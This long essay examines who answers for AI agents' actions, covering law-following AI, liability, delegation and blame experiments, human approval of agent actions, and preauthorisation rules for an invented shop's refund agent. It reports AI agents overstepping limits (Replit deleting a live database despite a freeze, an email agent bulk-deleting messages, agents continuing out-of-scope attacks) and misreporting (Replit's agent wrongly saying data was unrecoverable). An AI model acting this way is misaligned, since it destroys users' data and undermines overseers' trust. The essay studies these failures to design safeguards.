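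Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, makes a less troubling comparison between AI systems and Spanish entities that lack legal personality. Spanish tax law, for example, can treat an estate as a taxpayer before any heir has accepted it. But the estate contains property that can be used to pay the tax, and a human files the return.

Critics say that AI systems are tools, and nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Current models can read laws and reason about them with some reliability. Without such duties, an organisation could replace employees who might refuse an unlawful order with software that would carry it out. This matters most in government, where legal immunities often protect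 officials and the state from lawsuits. It could also matter in the invented shop if a manager told the agent to reject valid claims until customers gave up, an order that a clerk could refuse and that a law-following agent would be designed to refuse.

Many laws depend on what someone knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, its written reasoning and eventually its internal workings. Alternatively, lawmakers could write rules for AI systems that don't require knowledge or intent. An agent might then break a rule against deceiving customers if it made a false statement to get their money and a reasonable person with the same information would have expected it to harm them.

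Giving AI agents duties of their own could make it easier to hold the shop liable, because it could solve the problem *Woodland* left open of how to apply a test of carelessness to software. If the law set a standard for the agent's own conduct, a court could find that the agent had breached it and order the shop to pay, as it would order an employer to pay for an employee's wrong.

The proposal relies on design more than on punishment, so its success depends on whether developers can build agents that reliably obey. Agents can recognise that an action is outside their scope and still take it, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. O'Keefe and colleagues focus mainly on future agents that match human experts, and they present their article as a first step. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop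 on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.

### Group agency and moral responsibility

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be responsible in its own right, not just as shorthand for its members. Part of their case rests on a puzzle about voting. Suppose that a committee of three must pay a refund if the goods were faulty and the customer returned them in time:

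| | Were the goods faulty? | Did they come back in time? | Should the shop pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the committee's three members accepts each condition for a refund, but a majority also rejects the refund. If the committee follows its findings on the conditions, it has to pay even though two members would refuse, so its decision is not simply what most of its members think.

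List and Pettit hold that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. They state these conditions without reference to a human brain or feelings. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List tentatively extends the argument to AI systems, which might also meet the conditions.

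The refund agent faces choices that matter to customers, but it is much less clear that it understands those choices. A committee gets its understanding from members who know what it is like to be cheated, and the agent has no such members. It can write a sensible paragraph about fairness, but that shows little if it decides the same case differently when a customer rewords the complaint. The Hugging Face agents raise the same difficulty. Going ahead with the attack while understanding that it was wrong would be an ordinary reason to blame a person, but the case for blaming the agents is weak if their statements about scope had little connection with what they did. Researchers could investigate whether a system has this understanding by testing whether its moral judgements predict its conduct in unfamiliar cases.

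### What a company has that an AI system would need

Companies can be liable without having a human mind, but O'Keefe and colleagues themselves observe that the law regulates corporations by regulating the people through whom they act.

| What a company has | How it helps after a harm | What an AI system would need | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Victims can collect compensation | Its own money, or insurance | Its owner at first, and later perhaps its own earnings |
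| Officers | Courts can punish those who took part | A decision-maker that penalties can influence | Nobody at present, unless a human takes the role |
| Owners | They lose money, so they press managers to take care | Someone with money at stake | Human investors, as in an A-corp |
| A registered identity | Victims know whom to sue | An identity that survives copying and updates | The state and the developer |

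Humans or the state would have to supply everything in the table except a decision-maker that responds to penalties. Present models are not decision-makers of this kind, and until they are, fining an AI system indirectly fines whoever put money into it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* refers to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner let an enslaved person manage. The owner's liability was usually limited to the value of the fund, but creditors could also recover what he had gained from a transaction, and could sue him for the whole debt if he had authorised it.

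### An AI entity with too little money

Suppose the invented shop moves its refund agent into a separate AI entity and gives the entity £20,000. The agent saves the shop £60,000 a year in wages. After two years, it overloads the websites of twenty small couriers while checking on missing parcels, and each courier loses £15,000. The chance of such an accident was 25% a year, and monitoring, at £40,000 a year, would have prevented it.

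| | If the shop is liable | If only the AI entity is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss to the couriers | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Compensation they receive | £300,000 | £20,000 |
| Loss left unpaid | £0 | £280,000 |
| Shop's expected cost each year without monitoring | £75,000 | £5,000 |
| Is monitoring worth £40,000 a year to the shop? | Yes | No |

Each courier receives £1,000 instead of £15,000. The shop loses the £20,000 it put in but keeps the £120,000 it saved in wages. It had no financial reason to pay for the monitoring, although skipping it would be negligent under Learned Hand's test. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* warns that AI persons without independent assets would be effectively "judgment-proof", so victims could win in court and still collect nothing.

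Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability as a starting point, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but they are open to changing it. They point out that courts can "pierce the veil", making owners pay personally, if the owners gave a company too little capital, and that humans would remain liable for negligently creating a harmful system. The couriers would have a good argument on both grounds, but they would have to persuade a court. In a 1991 study, the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of about 1,600 US cases.

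Compulsory insurance would protect the couriers more dependably. To cover the full £300,000, an insurer would have to charge at least £75,000 a year without monitoring but could charge far less with it, so the shop would again have a reason to pay for monitoring. But the law could require the shop itself to buy this policy, without creating a new legal person. The need to compensate victims is therefore a poor reason for AI personhood, which would be justified only if it made the agent more careful.

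### Adding a responsible party without releasing the humans

Most advocates of AI duties do not want to excuse humans. O'Keefe and colleagues say that duties for agents should not deflect accountability from developers and users. Under the A-corp proposal, owners could lose their investment and would still answer for their own negligence. The law already holds both employees and employers responsible in some cases. If a delivery driver carelessly injures someone while working, both the driver and the employer are liable. An AI system could likewise have duties while the delegator remains fully responsible. The dispute is over whether the system's duties should reduce what the humans owe, as limited liability would.

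A fair transfer of responsibility would have to resemble a shop hiring a courier firm as an independent contractor. The firm decides how to do the work, can turn down jobs and carries its own insurance, and the shop is not normally liable for the firm's negligence.

For an AI system to take over responsibility in this way, it would need a registered identity, and the law would have to require enough assets or insurance to cover the harm it could cause and stop its owners from draining them. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, adds that every agent should have an identifiable owner with the power to shut it down. Independent tests would also need to show that the prospect of penalties made the system more careful without making it hide evidence or resist shutdown, and that this stayed true after it was copied or updated. To share moral responsibility as well, the system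 would need to understand why an action was wrong and reliably act on that understanding.

These conditions are in tension with the controls that make delegation safe. A contractor's independence partly justifies shifting responsibility to it, but the hypothetical shop writes its agent's instructions, sets its limits and can switch it off. That control resembles an employer's, and the shop should not give it up merely to escape liability. Some duties, such as the council's duty to the pupil in *Woodland*, would stay with the delegator even if an AI system met every condition.

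## How people behave when they delegate to AI or approve its actions

The argument for leaving responsibility with the shop assumes that its managers will take care because they expect to answer for the results. Many deployers also require a person to approve each action as a safeguard, which assumes that the person will notice a bad one. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found reasons to doubt them.

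### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people ask machines to do when cheating pays. In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

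| Who reports | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program that follows rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learns from examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program that pursues a goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

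In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of program the researchers offered, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" has to spell out the lie, while turning a dial towards profit brings in the same money without that discomfort. Similarly, a manager at the invented shop who would never write "refuse valid claims" might tell the agent to keep refunds as low as possible and leave it to work out how.

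Vague instructions cannot fully explain the dishonesty, because honesty fell by 20 percentage points even when participants had to write exact rules. The researchers had not expected that drop. The dial's design may also have widened the gap in honesty, since only one of its seven positions counted as honest and someone choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of picking it. Some participants may have taken the "maximize profit" setting as permission to be dishonest because the researchers had provided it. Relabeling the dial did not change the result, but the new labels still presented profit as a legitimate choice. The direction of the effect is credible because it appeared in both experiments, but the percentages are a poor guide to how people would behave in a business, where more than 25 cents is at stake and an employer may find out.

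It is also uncertain whether the participants felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked them how guilty and responsible they felt, but could not clearly interpret the answers. The experiments show that people behave worse when they delegate in certain ways, and a weaker sense of responsibility is one plausible reason.

Most people instruct current agents in ordinary language, so the researchers also had 390 participants write instructions for a human and for an AI model. The participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, close to the rate for exact rules and far below the rate for the dial. They did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a further task, agents declared income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants intended AI agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but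 statistically significant difference.

The human and AI agents differed much more. Human agents carried out about 40% of the instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls and about a quarter of those to declare no income, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% and 60% of these instructions, respectively. An explicit ban on misreporting reduced the models' rates, and all four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. But the result supports O'Keefe and colleagues' worry about using AI to replace employees who might refuse an unlawful order.

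Delegation can also improve behaviour. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) used a game in which players pay into a common fund and risk losing the rest of their money if the group pays in too little. Groups cooperated more when players delegated their moves to an artificial agent. One likely reason is that players who set their strategy in advance cannot abandon it when tempted or irritated. In the die experiment, by contrast, deciding in advance only made it easier to avoid stating the lie explicitly.

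Delegating to a machine can also make the people who deal with it less honest. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite research by Cohn and others in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a human. Customers might therefore falsely report more missing parcels to the shop's agent than they did to its clerks, in which case a loss estimate based on the clerks' records would be too low.

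### Delegating to another person

Experiments on delegation between people predate AI agents and measure how others treat the delegator afterwards, which the die experiments do not. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) starts from the idea that someone may hire an agent to avoid taking direct responsibility for selfishness. Participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants tended to hire the agents who gave away the least, so they could get a selfish result without choosing the amount themselves.

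*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured blame by letting people spend points to punish one another. Each group had four players and 20 points. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and player B and 1 each to the other two. He could also let B decide. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

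When A chose the unfair split himself, he lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When he delegated and B chose it, A lost 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Delegating cut A's punishment by 69%, even though he could have guaranteed a fair split. The A players seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible and 17% did when it was not. When other groups played ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, and the punishers did not learn to hold the delegators more responsible.

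Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility that predicted these punishments better than measures based on unequal outcomes or on intentions. It asks how far each person's choice raised the probability of the unfair split. Let *p* be the probability of that split before anyone has chosen, and *q* the probability that B will choose it if A delegates. If A delegates, B is unfair, and *q* is larger than *p*, their shares of responsibility are:

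A's share = (q − p) / (1 − p)

B's share = (1 − q) / (1 − p)

In the main experiment, 14 of 36 groups ended with the unfair split, so *p* was 0.39. Of the 20 B players who had to decide, 8 chose the unfair split, so *q* was 0.40. These figures give A about 2% of the responsibility and B about 98%, because delegating hardly changed the odds of an unfair split. The punishers were harder on A than that, and he lost about a quarter of the points they deducted from the two players.

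The measure may describe how people assign blame, but it is a poor guide to who should answer for a refund agent. If the agent made as many mistakes as the clerks it replaced, the managers' decision to use it would not have made mistakes more likely, so by this measure they would bear no responsibility for any of the agent's mistakes.

In another version, A could delegate to a computerised die with a 40% chance of an unfair result. A's punishment after an unfair roll was 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when he chose the unfair split himself. So people partly excuse someone who delegates to a random device, though less than someone who delegates to a person. Like the die, an AI agent is unaffected by fines, but like player B, it appears to weigh the options. *Hiding Behind Machines: Artificial Agents May Help to Evade Punishment* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports experimental evidence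 that delegating to such agents may help people avoid punishment.

When punishment was possible, 63% of groups ended with the fair split if A had to decide and 61% if he could delegate. Delegation barely reduced fairness, perhaps because B could expect punishment too. If the delegate is an AI agent with nothing to lose, a weakness DeBardeleben identified, punishing it deters nobody. The comparison is only suggestive, since each version involved about 35 groups of students in Zurich playing for a few francs.

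People may even blame a delegate who had no real choice. In *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013), the intermediary could choose only between two unfair options. Players who acted selfishly through the intermediary still received less punishment than those who acted directly, and the intermediary received more punishment than when the first player chose directly. The experiment is close to a controlled version of Elish's moral crumple zone.

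Having someone else announce a decision does not always shift the blame for it. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how much money recipients would get. When it was possible to shift blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson, rather than the decision-maker, announced an unfair decision. The researchers attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. A shop that uses a chatbot to announce unpopular refusals might similarly annoy customers with both the refusal and the way it is delivered.

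These experiments suggest that public blame will be an unreliable way to hold delegators responsible. They do not refute the view that delegators stay responsible, because that view concerns who ought to answer, not whom people blame. If customers tend to excuse managers once someone or something else has made the decision, the managers' duty has to come from law, contracts or a written assignment made before anything goes wrong.

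### Approving each action

A deployer can try to keep the delegator involved by asking for approval before every action, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long did by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announces that an automated check will replace most of these prompts by default, and reports an experiment on how well people used them.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the researchers were studying their approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The actual command did not change, so approving the prompt did no damage.

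Testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other missed, which makes it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
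| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table shows that the human reviewers would have added little to the check. Together, the reviewers and the check would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The reviewers rarely caught what the check overlooked, stopping just 5% of the commands it had allowed.

Testers also did worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Boredom and habit are plausible reasons. The rarity of bad commands may be another, because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers who searched cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reliable agent creates similar conditions for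 its reviewer, who may see hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one.

The experiment has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that users could safely do without the prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. People who could lose a month's work might read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users.

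The comparison also counts only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100% and be useless, so a deployer also needs to know how often the check stops harmless work. The 13.6% figure still doesn't look like effective control, but it is a result from one test, not a general rate at which people notice danger.

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code in ordinary use. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because an attentive user would approve just as many if 97% of the proposed commands were harmless and useful. The experiment is better evidence because its designers knew which commands should be refused.

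Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39% of plans. This shows that users will say no to the agent when they have a view on the subject. A programmer usually knows what she wants built, but may have no opinion on the individual commands needed to build it. The figure does not show that people would spot a harmful step in a long plan, since many of the rejections probably have nothing to do with danger and a user may just prefer another approach.

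Many users have stopped at least some permission prompts from appearing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. A company that relies on its staff to approve each action therefore needs to check that the prompts still appear.

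Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users were doing their own work, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they had chosen how to supervise the agent, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions from users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data. The result agrees with the experiment but cannot show that manual approval caused the extra harm.

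Suppose the invented shop asks a clerk to approve each of the agent's 400 daily refunds, two of which are fraudulent. If she stopped fraud at the testers' average rate, she would catch about two of the fourteen cases in a seven-day week. None of these studies involved approving refunds, and she might do much better because she understands refunds and could check order histories, but the shop would have to measure her catch rate to know.

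Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare enough for someone to give each one proper attention, but it would be hard to defend if reviewers had already answered fifty other prompts.

### Supervision by experienced users

Turning off approvals does not necessarily mean that a user has stopped supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, used data from Claude Code to compare new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet users with more experience also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work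 between the agent starting and stopping.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. If so, the rise in automatic approval is less worrying than it looks, because experienced users are still paying attention, but at a different point in the process.

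The data fit that interpretation but don't establish it. Users who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start. Not every interruption is a safety measure, either. When Anthropic had its model classify the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), while 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption rate also cannot show whether people interrupted the turns that most needed it. The study covers one company's products, and most of the evidence on how behavior varies with experience comes from software engineers, who can often read the agent's work and undo it.

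On Anthropic's wider service for businesses, the share of actions with some form of human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% in the simplest tasks to 67% in highly complex ones. The company suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It could not see every safeguard its customers had built, so a person may have reviewed some of the remaining 33% later.

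A person supervising an agent also needs enough time to stop it. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, and even an experienced engineer who was watching might not have stopped it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its business service were irreversible, which is reassuring for most work. The share could be far higher in a business whose agent mainly sends payments or emails, and watching the agent would protect that business much less.

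### Making people accountable for their checks

If people approve too readily because they have little to lose, making them answer for their approvals might help. Psychologists tested this idea long before AI agents existed, in research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's advice even though better information contradicts it.

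*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment in which participants performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants made fewer errors from over-relying on the aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability can therefore reduce over-reliance, at least in a short laboratory session.

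The evidence for this result is weaker among professionals. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with airline pilots and found that telling them they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people more careful even if being told they are accountable does not, but it could also be that careful pilots both check more and describe themselves as accountable.

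People may accept responsibility for an AI system without behaving much differently. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* (MIT Sloan Management Review) describes two older studies of self-driving cars by its authors. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when using the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency. The more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay alert enough to do so. A signed statement that a clerk is responsible for an AI agent's refunds could have as little effect on the clerk's behavior.

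Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) broader review of accountability research helps to explain the mixed results. They found that people think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they do not know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. A clerk who knows her manager wants the queue cleared by five o'clock is accountable for speed, so she will probably approve refunds faster.

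Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong advice when it was easier to check, and the money they could earn by being right also affected how much they relied on it. This suggests that accountability raises the reward for checking but will achieve little if checking remains very laborious. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) changed the procedure, for example by making people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. These changes reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

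Warnings and extra reviewers are weaker remedies. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and pairs of people did no better than individuals. Requiring a second person to approve each refund might therefore prevent few additional errors, while adding another person who could be blamed for them.

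These findings do not show that accountability would have improved the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, because the researchers did not vary what the testers had to answer for. Researchers could easily test this by telling half the testers at the start that they would have to explain several of their approvals to an expert, then comparing how many dangerous commands each half blocked early in the session and after fifty prompts.

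Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and to see how many they catch. The invented shop could run a small version of this test by mixing a few made-up bad refunds into its clerk's queue and cancelling the payment for any she approved. It would then learn how reliably she catches bad refunds.

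## Approving each action or approving a class of actions in advance

Planting refunds would help the shop measure how well its clerk approves payments, but not decide which payments need her approval. The shop could have her approve every refund before the agent pays it, or it could approve in advance all refunds that meet stated conditions and send her only the others.

### The case for approving each action

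A person who approves a payment as it happens can use whatever she knows at that moment. Suppose a customer returns a £40 kettle and mentions that it gave her an electric shock. Under a rule about prices and dates, this is an ordinary return. A clerk would pay the refund and also report the shock, because other customers own the same model. According to South, Marro and colleagues (2025) in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, the main advantage of asking a person during the work is that users do not have to define every edge case in advance.

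Approving each action also limits the damage from a mistake. A clerk who misjudges one £50 refund costs the shop £50, and she may judge the next one correctly. A mistake in a rule that approves refunds in advance is repeated with every payment the rule covers until somebody notices.

When a clerk approves each refund, it is also clear who decided to pay it. She can explain what she saw and why she thought the refund was right. If the agent instead pays under a rule that a manager wrote in March, the person who has to explain a payment in October may never have read the rule.

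These advantages matter most for actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo, which is where IMDA also wants human checkpoints. Tomašev and colleagues would similarly give agents standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. In fields such as healthcare, they would grant access only when a task needs it and until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate.

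But these advantages depend on the clerk looking at each case, and the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown apparently did not check them carefully. South and colleagues call this "prompt fatigue". Tomašev and colleagues propose interrupting people less often, so that routine work goes through and a written justification or manual step is required when a case is uncertain or serious. The shop would then need a way to tell which refunds are routine.

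### The three functions of an approval

When the clerk approves a refund, she checks the facts, such as whether the item came back and when the customer bought it. She also judges whether the shop ought to pay in a case like this, and she makes herself answerable for the decision.

One person doesn't have to do all three at once. For most refunds the judgement is always the same, because the shop ought to repay anyone who returns an item on time. Repeating that judgement hundreds of times a day doesn't improve it. The facts vary, but most are in databases that software can read without fatigue.

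Under preauthorisation, a manager exercises judgement once, when she sets the conditions, and a program then checks whether each payment meets them. She remains answerable for every payment that does, much as a doctor answers for a standing order that lets nurses give a certain drug.

Approving a class of payments in advance moves the duty to explain them from the clerk to the manager. That is fair, since the clerk never sees the payments, and it makes it harder to use her as a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little control over. The manager's judgement also matters more, because one decision now covers hundreds of payments.

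### The parts of a preauthorisation

A preauthorisation should be complete enough that someone who didn't help write it could tell from it whether the agent may make a particular payment. It needs seven parts.

| Part | In the invented shop |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Paying a refund on an order. The agent may not refuse a refund or change an order. |
| Conditions | The customer bought the item within the past 30 days, the warehouse has scanned the return, and the order has had no earlier refund. |
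| Limits | £50 for each refund and £8,000 a day in total |
| Expiry | 90 days after the grant |
| Record | The order, the amount, the card, the result of each test and the version of the conditions in force |
| Escalation rule | Any request that fails a condition or would exceed a limit goes to a clerk. |
| Named grantor | The head of customer service |

Under the escalation rule, the agent may not turn customers away. If the shop extends its returns period to sixty days and forgets to update the conditions, returns made after the old deadline go to a clerk, who can refund them. The mistake uses staff time, but no customer wrongly loses a refund because of it.

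A program that the agent cannot alter must be able to test each condition when the payment occurs. "Pay genuine claims" fails this requirement because no program can look up whether a claim is genuine. "The warehouse has scanned the return" meets it if the payment program reads the warehouse's database itself. If the program relies on the agent's report of the scan instead, a customer can get past the condition by misleading the agent.

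The same goes for running totals and for the rules themselves. A limit held only in an agent's memory stops working if that memory is lost. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who let an AI agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and to take no action until she agreed. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

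If a customer sends two messages about one order and two copies of the agent handle them at the same time, each may find no earlier refund and issue one. The payment program therefore has to check for an earlier refund and mark the order as refunded in a single step.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and databases, from limits on tasks. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a rule that a folder is read-only. An exact rule for an open-ended task, like drafting a financial report, is much harder to write. Plain language describes such tasks well, but a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings, and an attacker can trick a language model into misreading it. South and colleagues therefore recommend using exact limits on resources as the foundation and adding plain-language instructions as guidance.

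South and colleagues also suggest a way to write the exact limits on an agent's access. A user might ask for an agent to have access to a project's folders but not to its financial ones. A language model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user corrects and approves. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors in the translation, especially as lists get longer, and they leave testing its reliability to future work. A shop with six or seven conditions can check each by hand, but a hospital with thousands of permissions would be relying on a kind of review that people do badly.

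### The time saved and the money at risk

A clerk who spends two minutes on each of 400 daily requests needs 800 minutes a day. Suppose 340 of them meet the conditions for advance approval. The agent pays those, and the clerk handles the other 60 in 120 minutes.

This works only if the refunds are small. If the 340 refunds average £20, they total £6,800, which is within the £8,000 daily limit. If each were for £50, the agent would reach the limit after 160 payments and the remaining 180 would go to the clerk.

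If every payment were wrong, the shop's loss would depend on how soon someone checked:

| When someone checks | Most the shop could lose first |
|---|---|
| Every day | £8,000 |
| Every week | £56,000 |
| Only at expiry, after 90 days | £720,000 |

The same written permission can therefore be sensible or reckless, depending on how the AI is supervised. These figures also depend on the payment program enforcing the limit and the check finding the problem.

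Suppose a clerk spends an hour checking 30 randomly chosen payments from the day, which brings her total to 180 minutes. If the agent got everything wrong, she would know at once. If it got one payment in a hundred wrong, she would see no bad payments on about 74% of days, but the chance of missing the fault for a whole week would be only about 12%. In that week the agent would make around 24 wrong payments, worth roughly £480. Sampling suits this shop because the faults it tends to miss lose little money. It would suit a hospital much less, since an error rate of one dose in a hundred could kill someone before sampling revealed it.

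A lower limit reduces the possible loss but takes more staff time. With a daily limit of £2,000, the agent would stop after 100 average refunds. The clerk would then need 10 hours to handle the remaining 300 requests.

Some payment systems are beginning to support such ceilings. AP2, a payment protocol for AI agents, uses signed mandates that authorise an agent to spend money on someone's behalf. Tomašev and colleagues note that a mandate caps what the delegator can lose, but that AP2 cannot verify whether the agent did the work well and has no built-in way to get the money back.

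### How a preauthorisation can fail

The conditions in the table have a serious gap because none of them compares the refund with the price the customer paid. If the agent again mistakes a shoe size for a price and refunds £45 on a £20 pair, the payment meets every condition. The conditions also don't require the money to go back to the card the customer used. Clerks checked the price and refunded the original card out of habit, so nobody wrote these steps down.

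The shop could find some of these gaps before it grants the authority by running the conditions over six months of old requests and looking at each one the conditions would have approved but a clerk refused or changed. Each of these cases points to something the clerks knew that the conditions leave out. This test cannot reveal a condition needed for a situation that has never come up.

Conditions can also go out of date, even if nobody changes their wording. South and colleagues call this "contextual drift". Suppose that on day 35 the warehouse moves its scanner from the inspection bench to the loading door. A scan used to mean that someone had looked at the goods, but now it means only that a box has arrived, so the agent pays even when the box is empty.

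The problem would last another 55 days, until the authority expires, so the shop should also list the changes that suspend the authority at once. These might include a new version of the model, a new returns policy or a change to any system that supplies the facts used to check the conditions. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic suspension when monitoring flags suspicious behaviour. That might catch a sudden rise in refunds for empty boxes, but not a slow one.

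Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone with an illicit aim can split it into steps that each look innocent, so the harm is visible only when someone looks at them together. For example, a fraudster who wants £180 could place four £45 orders and send back boxes of sand instead of the goods. Each refund would meet the conditions. Monthly limits for each customer and each card would help, although fraudsters can use several names.

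Approving each action doesn't solve this problem, because four different clerks could approve the four refunds, each with good reason. Huang imagines a record of 47 approvals that gives no indication of where they were leading. Someone has to look at the total, whether actions are approved one at a time or as a class in advance.

People and software can treat an old approval as covering something new. A manager might let the agent pay one loyal customer £80, and the agent might take this as permission to pay the next one £80. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that automated approvers can also misjudge what a user's consent covers. An exception should therefore name the order it applies to and end once the agent has used it.

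### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing what they want. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission.

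SaaStr reports the loss of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. It says that there was a freeze on changes, backed by eleven warnings in capital letters, and that the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries returned no results.

The agent then told Lemkin that it could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack was less sympathetic than most coverage, pointing out that Replit's introductory guide already described the function and said it covered database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, which is a good reason for a delegator to have a way to check the damage without relying on the agent.

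Huang uses the case to separate three things that delegators easily confuse: the task, which people authorise in ordinary language; the single operations, which the software permits or blocks; and the outcome, where the consequences appear. Lemkin authorised the agent to build an app, and the agent could run database commands because building the app required them. Nobody authorised the loss of the data, but no control applied to outcomes.

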